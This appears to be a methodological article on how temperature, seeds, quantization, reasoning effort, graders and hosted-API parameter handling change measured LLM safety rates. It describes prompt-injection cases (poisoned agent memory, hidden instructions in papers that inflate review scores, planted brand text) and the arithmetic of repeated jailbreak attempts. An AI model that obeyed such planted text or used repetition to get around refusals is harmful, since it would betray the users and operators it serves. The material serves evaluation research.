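# How model choice, temperature, context length and prompt structure change the results of language model security tests

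## What the tests measure and what an evaluator can change

Companies build chat assistants on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text, and use them to answer customers, read email and search documents. Security tests measure how often an assistant invents a fact, refuses a harmless question, follows an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page, repeats text it should keep private, or gives help that its operator forbids. The evaluator sends a fixed set of prompts, grades the replies and reports a percentage. That percentage can change when the evaluator changes the sampling settings, the length or layout of the input, the server or the grader, even if the prompts and the model's name stay the same.

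### How a chat model produces an answer

Software on the server first joins the messages of a conversation into one string, using a chat template that marks who wrote each message. The string usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions on tone, role and limits and which users normally do not see. The software then splits the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary.

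The model uses these tokens to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The result is an estimate of P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The software picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer string. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop token by token. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the reply reaches a length limit.

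An evaluator can change the rule a model uses to pick each token, and *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common rules. Greedy decoding, which is selected by setting the temperature to 0, always takes the highest-scoring token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature divides the scores before the draw, so higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

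Suppose the first token of a model's reply to a borderline request has a 0.55 probability of starting a refusal and a 0.45 probability of starting an answer. Greedy decoding will, in principle, start with the refusal every time. With the same prompt and the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), sampling at temperature 1 will start with an answer in about 45 runs out of 100. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, the first token can determine the rest of the reply.

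All of this has to fit in the context window, the most tokens a model can take in at once. Claude Platform Docs' *Glossary* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the text the model learned from. Under the University of Virginia's definition, the window includes both input and output, so a long document leaves less room for the reply. The advertised window, the window an operator configures and the length over which the model still works well can all differ.

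### Five kinds of test

| Test | Harmless example item | What the grader counts | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A leaflet gives a library's opening hours; the question asks who founded the library | The reply names a founder | Fabrication rate |
| Refusal, harmless request | "How do I kill a stuck Python process?" | The reply declines | Refusal rate on harmless requests |
| Refusal, harmful request | "Write a five-star review of a toaster I have never used" | The reply declines | Refusal rate on harmful requests |
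| Prompt injection | The assistant summarises a recipe page in which a planted line asks for the word "marigold" | The summary includes "marigold" | Attack success rate |
| Data leakage | The system prompt holds an invented code word marked private; the user asks about the assistant's instructions | The code word appears in the reply | Leak rate |
| Unsafe completion | The toaster request again | The reply contains a usable review | Unsafe-completion rate |

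The fabrication rate covers only questions with no answer in the supplied material. A system that replies "the document does not say" to everything scores 0%, so an evaluator also needs the error rate on questions that do have an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 49.50% for Llama 3.1 70B, with inputs of about 32,000 tokens and each model at its most favourable settings. Only 7 of the 35 models had rates below 10%.

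Refusal needs two rates for a similar reason: a system that declines everything gets full marks on harmful requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, computes both from the number of refusals r among n requests:

H = (r_harmful + 0.5) / (n_harmful + 1)

F = (r_harmless + 0.5) / (n_harmless + 1)

The small additions keep either rate from reaching exactly 0 or 1, where z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, is infinite. In signal detection theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures how readily the model refuses, with a lower c meaning more refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, and a new system prompt raises those counts to 97 and 25. The model scores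 better on harmful requests, but d′ stays at about 2.5 while c falls from 0 to about −0.57, which means it refuses more readily without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

A refusal rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which prompt set was used. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent the same public prompts to six hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, and between 15.2% and 45.2% on the newer FalseReject. The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals, so an evasive reply raises the rate even if it contains no explicit refusal.

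Attack success rate depends on the number of attempts allowed. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds against the same system is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, therefore recorded each attack result with its target model, judge (a language model that grades replies), access assumptions and number of attempts allowed. It gave a high success rate no extra weight when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

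The leak rate depends on the matching rule. A search for the exact code word misses translations and paraphrases, and these misses may matter far more for a confidential system prompt than for a password.

Some replies to harmful requests neither refuse nor fully comply, so the unsafe-completion rate depends on how an evaluator counts them. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted replies to harmful requests into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused in 83.1% of replies, partially complied in 10.9% and fully complied in 5.9%. From the same replies, an evaluator could report an unsafe-completion rate of about 6% by counting only full compliance, or about 17% by including partial compliance.

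### Why a score belongs to a system

Two products can share one set of weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, so putting cybersecurity questions to both mostly compares safeguards. A test of one product can also collect replies from two models. When Fable 5 launched, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some topics, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

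A refusal can come from a classifier that stops the request before or during generation, from the model's own written reply, or from a filter on the finished output. In Jordan's measurements across 7,664 prompts, the classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 stopped 794 and the model itself wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refusals came from the classifier. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters. GPT-5.6 sol had 146 classifier blocks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. Changing the temperature cannot affect the outcome when a classifier stops a request before generation, because the request never reaches the sampler.

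Where the model runs determines how much of this an evaluator can see. With a local model, the evaluator downloads the weights and chooses the inference software, hardware and chat template. With a hosted model, the provider makes those choices and may change them without notice. Eight of the nine model identifiers in Jordan's study did not point to a fixed snapshot, so a rerun would test whichever version the provider is serving at the time. Running a model locally avoids this problem, but a wrong chat template or heavy compression of the weights can degrade the model without any error message.

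The question format and the grader are also part of the system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items and found gaps in measured safety of about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so the gaps reflect both format and scoring and do not show that the models behaved less safely in one format. Scoring alone can change results substantially. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports harmful-response rates for DeepSeek V3 from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve wordings of the judge's instructions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer on a mathematics benchmark, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical replies.

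### What an evaluator can change

Most of the settings below appear in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes refusal and red-team testing, but evaluators can change the same settings in a security test.

- Model and version: which weights run, and whether the name points to a fixed snapshot.
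- Safeguards: which input and output filters are active.
- Temperature, top-k and top-p: how far the draw can stray from the likeliest token.
- Random seed: the starting point of the random draws.
- Reasoning effort: how much the model reasons before it answers.
- Input length and position: how much text surrounds the key passage, and where in the text it sits.
- System prompt: what the operator tells the model before the user speaks.
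- Prompt format: the chat template, the message roles, and multiple-choice or free answers.
- Scaffold: the code around the model that calls tools or splits a task into parts.
- Output limit: the length at which the reply stops, perhaps before the part that would count.
- Server: the provider, inference software, hardware and numerical precision of the weights.
- Grader: the person, program or judge that labels each reply, and its instructions.
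- Repeats: how many times each prompt runs, and how the evaluator combines the outcomes.

To learn how one setting affects the results, an evaluator records every setting, runs the test once as a baseline, and then changes only that setting and runs the test again.

### Average rate and consistency

Changing a setting can move the average rate, and it can separately change how consistently a given prompt gets the same outcome. Here are ten harmful requests under a baseline and two other settings, with R for a refusal and A for an answer.

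| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | A | A | A | 70% |
| Setting B | R | R | R | R | R | A | A | R | R | A | 70% |
| Setting C | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | A | 90% |

Setting B leaves the average unchanged, but the system now answers prompts 6 and 7, which it used to refuse, and refuses prompts 8 and 9, which it used to answer. Four of the ten outcomes have changed, so the flip rate is 40%. Setting C raises the average by 20 points with a flip rate of 20%, because both changes go the same way. In general, if u prompts out of n move towards refusal and d move away from it, the flip rate is (u + d)/n, but the average shifts by only (u − d)/n because changes in opposite directions cancel.

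Cancellation on this scale is common in capability testing. Singh compared compressed models with their originals across 1,707 model-task pairs. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a starker case from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of answers. Switching the judge from GPT-4.1 to Gemini moved the overall score by 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Roughly 19% of outcomes also differed between two runs of the default setup three months apart, so an evaluator who never repeated the baseline would wrongly attribute about half of the changes to the new judge.

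In safety tests, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on each of four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once (the flip rate). Qwen3 8B had the highest refusal rate, 92.5%, and also the highest flip rate, 27.7%, while Gemma 3 12B had the lowest of both, 78.5% and 18.4%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model with a high refusal rate does not necessarily refuse consistently. Larsen also scored each prompt by the share of its runs that received the most common label, so a prompt with 16 refusals in 20 runs scores 0.8.

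Flip rates are hard to compare across studies that use different numbers of runs, because more runs give a rare outcome more chances to appear. A prompt that departs from its usual result 5% of the time will show a flip in about 10% of two-run tests and about 64% of twenty-run tests. There is less evidence on larger hosted models. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused once and sent each one four more times at the provider's default settings. The share with mixed outcomes ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the figure for GPT-5.6 sol could be from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how one counts replies on which the two judges disagreed. Jordan advises reading these shares as orders of magnitude and not using them to rank the models.

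## Temperature, random seeds and refusal

Larsen's flip rates of 18% to 28% combine runs at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A prompt's label can change between those runs because a different temperature changed the probabilities, or because a different seed produced a different draw from the same probabilities.

### How the settings act on one draw

Let zᵢ be the score that the model gives to token i. At temperature T, the probability of drawing that token is

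pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score changes nothing. A temperature below 1 stretches the differences and one above 1 shrinks them. As T approaches 0, the top token takes all the probability. The formula itself fails at T = 0, where it would divide by zero, so the software switches to greedy decoding.

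Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, "refuse" or "comply", and "refuse" scores 2 higher. The formula then reduces to p(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(2/T)). If "comply" scores 2 higher, the exponent becomes -2/T.

| Temperature | Chance of complying, "refuse" ahead by 2 | Chance of complying, "comply" ahead by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
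| 1.5 | 20.9% | 79.1% |

Raising the temperature makes the model comply more often on the first kind of prompt and less often on the second. (The same reasoning applies to invented facts, which become more likely only where the correct answer was ahead.)

A test set contains both kinds of prompt, so its average compliance can rise or fall as temperature increases. For example, a model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful prompts and answer the other 10 under greedy decoding. If the leading option is 2 ahead on every prompt, average compliance rises from 11.4% at T = 0.5 to 26.7% at T = 1.5. If the lead is instead 8 on the refused prompts and 1 on the answered ones, average compliance falls from 8.8% to 7.0% over the same range. Both sets score 10% at temperature 0, so the greedy result cannot be used to predict the direction of the change.

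A language model writes a reply by drawing many tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands, most of which make no sense in a given context. A high temperature makes the model more likely to draw those tokens. They can garble the reply, which may then be neither a refusal nor helpful.

Top-k and top-p remove tokens before the draw, which can turn a gradual temperature effect into a sudden one. In the first example, "refuse" has a probability of 88.1% at T = 1. If top-p is 0.85, that probability exceeds the threshold, so the software discards "comply" and the chance of complying drops from 11.9% to zero. At T = 1.5, "refuse" has a probability of only 79.1%, so "comply" stays in the draw with its full 20.9% chance. The change occurs near T = 1.15. These figures assume that the software applies the temperature before the top-p cut, which not all inference programs do. Setting top-k to 1 leaves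 a single token, so the temperature has no effect. A report that gives the temperature without top-p and top-k therefore does not give enough information to determine the probabilities.

Reusing a random seed should reproduce the same draws if the settings, software and hardware also match, although some variation can remain even at temperature 0. Changing the seed does not change any token's probability, so five seeds give five samples from the same distribution, which can easily miss an uncommon outcome. In the first example at T = 1, the model complies in about one run in eight, yet a five-seed test produces only refusals 53% of the time.

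### The chance of at least one unsafe answer

If each of k independent tries produces an unsafe answer with probability p, the chance that all are safe is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a prompt succeeds on 11.9% of tries, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 72%. For the same prompt, that chance is about 17% at temperature 0.5 and about 90% at temperature 1.5.

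The formula holds for one prompt. In a test set, p varies between prompts, and putting the average p into the formula overstates the share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer. Suppose p is 0 for half the prompts and 23.8% for the other half. The average is still 11.9%, but after ten tries only 47% of prompts have produced an unsafe answer, and more tries cannot raise that share above 50%.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work out the general case. They let P stand for the chance that one reply to a randomly chosen prompt is safe, so the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer in k tries is 1 − E[Pᵏ], where E is the average over prompts. Under an assumption about how many prompts lie close to the safest one, the share still without an unsafe answer shrinks roughly as

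C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

for large k. The safest prompts have a safe-reply probability of e^(−μ). If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is 0 and only the slow power of k remains. With ν = 0.5, for example, halving the remaining share takes four times as many tries. If every prompt had p = 11.9%, five or six extra tries would be enough to halve it, however many had gone before.

Larsen's results are consistent with some prompts being more likely than others to get a compliant reply. Full compliance averaged at least 3% at every temperature. If every combination of prompt and model had the same 3% chance of full compliance on each run, about 46% of them would have produced at least one fully compliant reply in 20 runs. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations, or 13%, did so.

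Repeated injection attempts show a similar gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Some attacks were evidently much less likely to work than others, or the attempts were not independent.

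Temperature affects how much the chance of an unsafe answer varies between prompts, which can change the at-least-once rate even if the average stays the same. Suppose greedy decoding always gives an unsafe answer to 20% of prompts and never to the rest. After ten tries per prompt, the at-least-once rate is still 20%. If a higher temperature gave every prompt a 20% chance of an unsafe answer on each try, the average would still be 20%, but the at-least-once rate after ten tries would be 89%.

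A similar effect explains a 2023 finding that decoding settings alone could weaken refusals in open models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the 2023 study sampled 392 replies per prompt and selected the one that looked most harmful, which is close to counting a success if any reply succeeded. They repeated the experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, both from 2023, with 100 harmful prompts and 49 replies per prompt at each setting. For the 13B model, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures in a range that went up to 2.0. The at-least-once rate still rose with temperature, because many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. The 7B model's single-try rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

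### Flips by temperature in four open models

Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The prompts were plain harmful requests with no added attack text, taken from two public sets (491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench). Larsen switched off top-p and top-k, used no system prompt, kept each model's default chat template and capped replies at 512 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 replies.

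The study's stability index is the share of a prompt's runs that received the most common label. It ranges from about 1/3 (an even split among the three labels) to 1 (full agreement). One request for copyrighted material received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

Holding the temperature fixed and varying only the seed isolates the effect of the draw. These are the shares of prompts whose label changed at least once in five runs:

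| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

In every model, the flip rate rises most between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so even a low temperature loses much of the consistency of greedy decoding. Between 0.3 and 1.0, Llama's flip rate keeps rising, while Qwen 3's barely changes. The average stability index falls only from 0.977 to 0.942, which looks small because most prompts get the same label every time at any temperature.

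Some of the flips at temperature 0 are grading errors. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5's five replies at temperature 0 were identical character for character, but the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of those prompts. At least 9 of the model's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. The number could be higher, since this check works only on identical replies.

Many flips also involve the middle label, partial compliance. Across all 20 runs, the four models' average flip rate is 24.9% with three labels. It drops to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. An evaluator who records only full compliance would therefore see fewer than half the flips.

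For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a small number of runs gives the same label as the majority of all five seeds, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

| Temperature | One run per prompt | Three runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

A single run on 876 prompts would mislabel about 11 at temperature 0 and about 85 at temperature 1. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average refusal rate, but they matter when identifying which requests get through. These counts are probably slightly low, because the single run is one of the five used to determine the majority label.

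The least stable requests concerned copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 in this group, with a mean index of 0.568. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, and 45.9% of replies complied. The 118 prompts about hacking had a mean index of 0.862, and 22% were unstable. All 15 prompts about self-harm were stable. Larsen attributes the copyright result to safety training that leaves it unclear whether reproducing protected text counts as harm. In the two-token example, refusing and complying would have similar scores on such prompts, so the outcome would depend on the random draw. The choice of prompts can therefore affect a flip rate as much as the temperature does, and a benchmark with fewer copyright requests would probably have made all four models look more stable.

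Within each model, prompts with more compliant replies had lower stability, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This is partly due to how the stability index is defined, because each compliant reply to a prompt that the model usually refuses reduces the majority by one.

Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1. Larsen suggests that text sampled at that temperature may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request, in which case the models had not become safer. Prompts on which "comply" was the more likely token may also have produced fewer compliant replies, as in the right-hand column of the two-token table. Larsen's three labels cannot separate these explanations. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave the judge a fourth label for incoherent replies, which would help separate them.

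### Average rates in other studies

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested harmful requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, averaging the results for each model configuration over five random seeds. The higher temperature raised the average harmfulness score of every Llama-based model but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. Larsen, by contrast, found the lowest compliance at temperature 1, though the two studies used different prompts and models and scored different things.

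*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 during evaluation changed attack success by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. The paper concludes that studies need not report this temperature. The evidence is thin for such a broad recommendation, because the evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed outcome moves the success rate by 10 points. Even if temperature didn't change average attack success, Larsen's results give a separate reason to report it, since it affects how far a single run can be trusted.

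### Quantization and temperature together

Operators often change the temperature and the precision of the weights at the same time. Quantization reduces precision by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model released with 16-bit weights needs about half the memory at 8 bits and about a quarter at 4, but rounding the weights slightly changes every score the model computes. These changes matter most when the scores for refusing and complying are nearly tied. Temperature also has its largest effect in those cases, so one might expect quantization and temperature to worsen each other's effects.

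Prasad and Pal (2026) tested this in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* with a factorial design, which pairs every quantization level with every temperature. They ran nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, covering 161 of the 162 possible combinations. A panel of six judge models graded about 322,000 replies, or roughly 2,000 per combination.

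4-bit quantization left attack success unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clear deterioration was in SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest baseline and where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mainly affected consistency. Flip rates reached 53.0% at temperature 1 in the vulnerable models, even where average attack success changed only modestly. That maximum is well above anything in Larsen's table, but the two studies used different models, prompts and judges.

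Prasad and Pal tested whether quantization and temperature compound by comparing their combined effect on attack success with the sum of their separate effects. For example, if quantization alone added 5 points and temperature alone added 3, a combined increase above 8 would indicate compounding. Their index of compounding ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly below zero, so the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum. The results for these nine models give no sign that low precision and high temperature are especially dangerous together, but an evaluator still has to test the model that will actually run.

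Results differ more widely among audits of quantization alone. Kaya cites one by Sahil Kadadekar in which the refusal rates of some compressed builds changed by up to 57 points, while no build in one popular 4-bit format changed by more than 3. Kaya's own experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model and the test. On 400 held-out jailbreak prompts under greedy decoding, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8%, against 45.0% for the original. Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 3 4B showed no significant change on the same prompts. In a separate stress test, where every reply continued from the same compliant opening, it was Qwen 2.5 3B that shifted, towards more harmful output.

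Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size. Compliance rose in some copies and fell in others, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors moved the estimates in the opposite direction, although neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original on its own. The result seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently, and careful audits of them can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

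Sampling makes these effects hard to see in single runs. In the stress test, Kaya ran the original weights twice at temperature 0.7, with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20. The two runs disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen 2.5 3B and 18.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. When one run used the 4-bit copy, disagreement was 18.1% and 19.4%. Most of that disagreement therefore appears even without quantization, but an evaluator who compared one sampled run of each version could easily blame quantization for all of it. The comparison also needs repeated runs of the original.

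### Temperature on injection tests

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 repeat an injection test at more than one temperature, usually as a side check. None finds a clear effect, but most had little chance of finding one because the attacks succeeded nearly every time.

*From Storage to Steering* (2026) planted malicious entries in the stored memory of agents, which are models that call tools to carry out tasks. The attack success rate was 100% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 97.2% at 0 and 100% at 0.5 and 1.0. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) hid instructions in 50 research papers and had DeepSeek-Chat review them on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 7.06 without the hidden text and between 9.88 and 10.00 with it, at four temperatures from 0 to 0.9.

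Success rates this close to 100% show that the attacks do not depend on a particular decoding setting, but they give little evidence of whether a higher temperature helps or hurts the attacks. In the two-token example, a logit lead of 8 for following the planted instruction gives it a 99.97% chance at T = 1 and still 99.5% at T = 1.5. *TRAP* (2025), which redirected the choices of agents built on open vision-language models, also reports nearly constant success across temperatures, again for an attack with a high success rate.

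*The Injection Paradox* (2026) left more room for movement. It placed text about a brand in the material that a model retrieves before recommending products, and compared hit rates for the brand at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. These are the results for the condition that combined the kinds of planted text:

| Model | Trials | No planted text, T = 1.0 | Planted text, T = 0.3 | Planted text, T = 1.0 |
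|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17% | 72% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 40% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 4% | 2% |

The planted text helped the brand with the first two models and backfired with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in any of these injection tests. Both patterns held at both temperatures. Changing the temperature moved the rates by at most 8 points, down for GPT-4o-mini and up for Claude Haiku 4.5. With 100 trials at each temperature, the 95% margin of error on the Haiku difference is about 14 points either way, so the results are consistent with a moderate effect or none. Finding out whether temperature raises or lowers the rates would take attacks that succeed about half the time and several hundred trials at each temperature.

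## Reasoning effort on hosted models that no longer accept a temperature

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have withdrawn or restricted temperature, top-p and top-k on most of their recent hosted models, so evaluators cannot repeat these temperature comparisons on many of them. Reasoning effort is the main control that remains.

### Which models still accept a temperature

Anthropic removed the settings in steps. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to Anthropic's migration notes. Since Claude Opus 4.7, any non-default value has caused an error. Anthropic's *Migration guide* documents the same behaviour for Opus 5, and the list of changes for Opus 5.5 does not include the settings' return. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries still define the three fields, so a test script can look correct and fail only when it sends a request.

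Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0. Google then deprecated temperature and the other two sampling settings on 21 July 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, as does Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Google plans to make future model generations return an error when a request includes them. Google Cloud's migration instructions for the Gemini 4 models tell developers to remove the settings but don't state whether a leftover value causes an error, so an evaluator should send each model a trial request.

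OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. An evaluator can therefore vary the temperature of GPT-6 Luna only with reasoning switched off, and the results may not apply to the same model when it reasons. The same restriction covers log probabilities, which would otherwise show how likely the model was to sample a different response when it refused.

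If a script doesn't set reasoning effort, moving it to a model with a different default effort can make the temperature setting unavailable. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that when a request leaves effort unset, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature but GPT-5.5 does not, because their default efforts differ.

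### How a dropped setting produces a false result

A server can apply an unsupported setting anyway, reject the request with an error, or ignore the setting and answer normally. Each leads to a different result in a temperature sweep, in which the evaluator runs the same prompts at several temperatures. The table uses the earlier two-token example, with "refuse" ahead by 2, and assumes that the provider's default temperature is 1.

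| Requested temperature | Compliance if the server applies the setting | If it ignores the setting | If it rejects other values and the script counts errors as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 11.9% | 0% |

When the server ignores the temperature setting, all three runs sample from the same distribution. With 1,000 replies at each temperature, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two runs is about 3 points. The evaluator could report that temperature changes compliance by at most 3 points, when the real difference between 0.5 and 1.5 is 19 points. Collecting more replies would narrow the margin of error without correcting the finding.

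Rejected requests are easier to notice only if the script records errors separately. In the last column, the model appears to comply only at its default temperature because the requests at other temperatures failed before reaching it.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same handling for Claude Sonnet 5. A sweep of these settings through OpenRouter would finish without a warning and show no effect.

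Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature but returns an error for a custom frequency or presence penalty (settings that discourage repetition), according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. An error for one unsupported setting therefore does not guarantee that the server would reject the others.

A temperature setting can also stop working when a provider changes the model behind a fixed name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has routed Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The API ignores sampling settings starting with 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, so an old temperature sweep of 3.5 Flash may now run on 3.6 Flash with no variation in temperature.

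Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for model interfaces, requires each response to include the temperature and top-p used to produce it. Testers can use this to detect a dropped setting, but only if the server reports the values it applied rather than copying the requested ones.

Another check is to compare how much a hosted model's replies vary at requested temperatures of 0 and 1. Replies normally vary less at 0, as they did in Larsen's tests. If the hosted model's replies vary just as much at 0 as at 1, the setting may not have reached the sampler.

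Effort settings can disappear in the same way. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort field on Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate "verbosity" field did change the effort. On older Claude models, it converts both "xhigh" and "max" to "high", so testing all three levels would run the same condition three times. In a bug report about the code editor Cursor, *BYOK does not send the "reasoning_effort" parameter for GPT-5.6 models*, a user captured the outgoing traffic and found that Cursor left the selected effort out of requests to custom endpoints.

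### How effort works and what happens when it is unset

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its final reply. Temperature changes the odds of each token directly, whereas effort changes how much of this text the model tends to write and therefore what the reply follows from. For a prompt x and an effort level e, the probability of an answer a is

P(a | x, e) = Σᵣ P(r | x, e) · P(a | x, r, e)

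where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text r. Suppose a model follows a planted instruction in 2% of runs in which its reasoning checks where the instruction came from, and in 40% of runs in which it does not. If the check appears in half the runs, the attack succeeds 21% of the time. If more effort raises that share to 90%, success falls to 5.8%. More effort would make no difference if the check had no effect on the answer, and it could raise the success rate if the extra reasoning mostly elaborated on the planted instruction.

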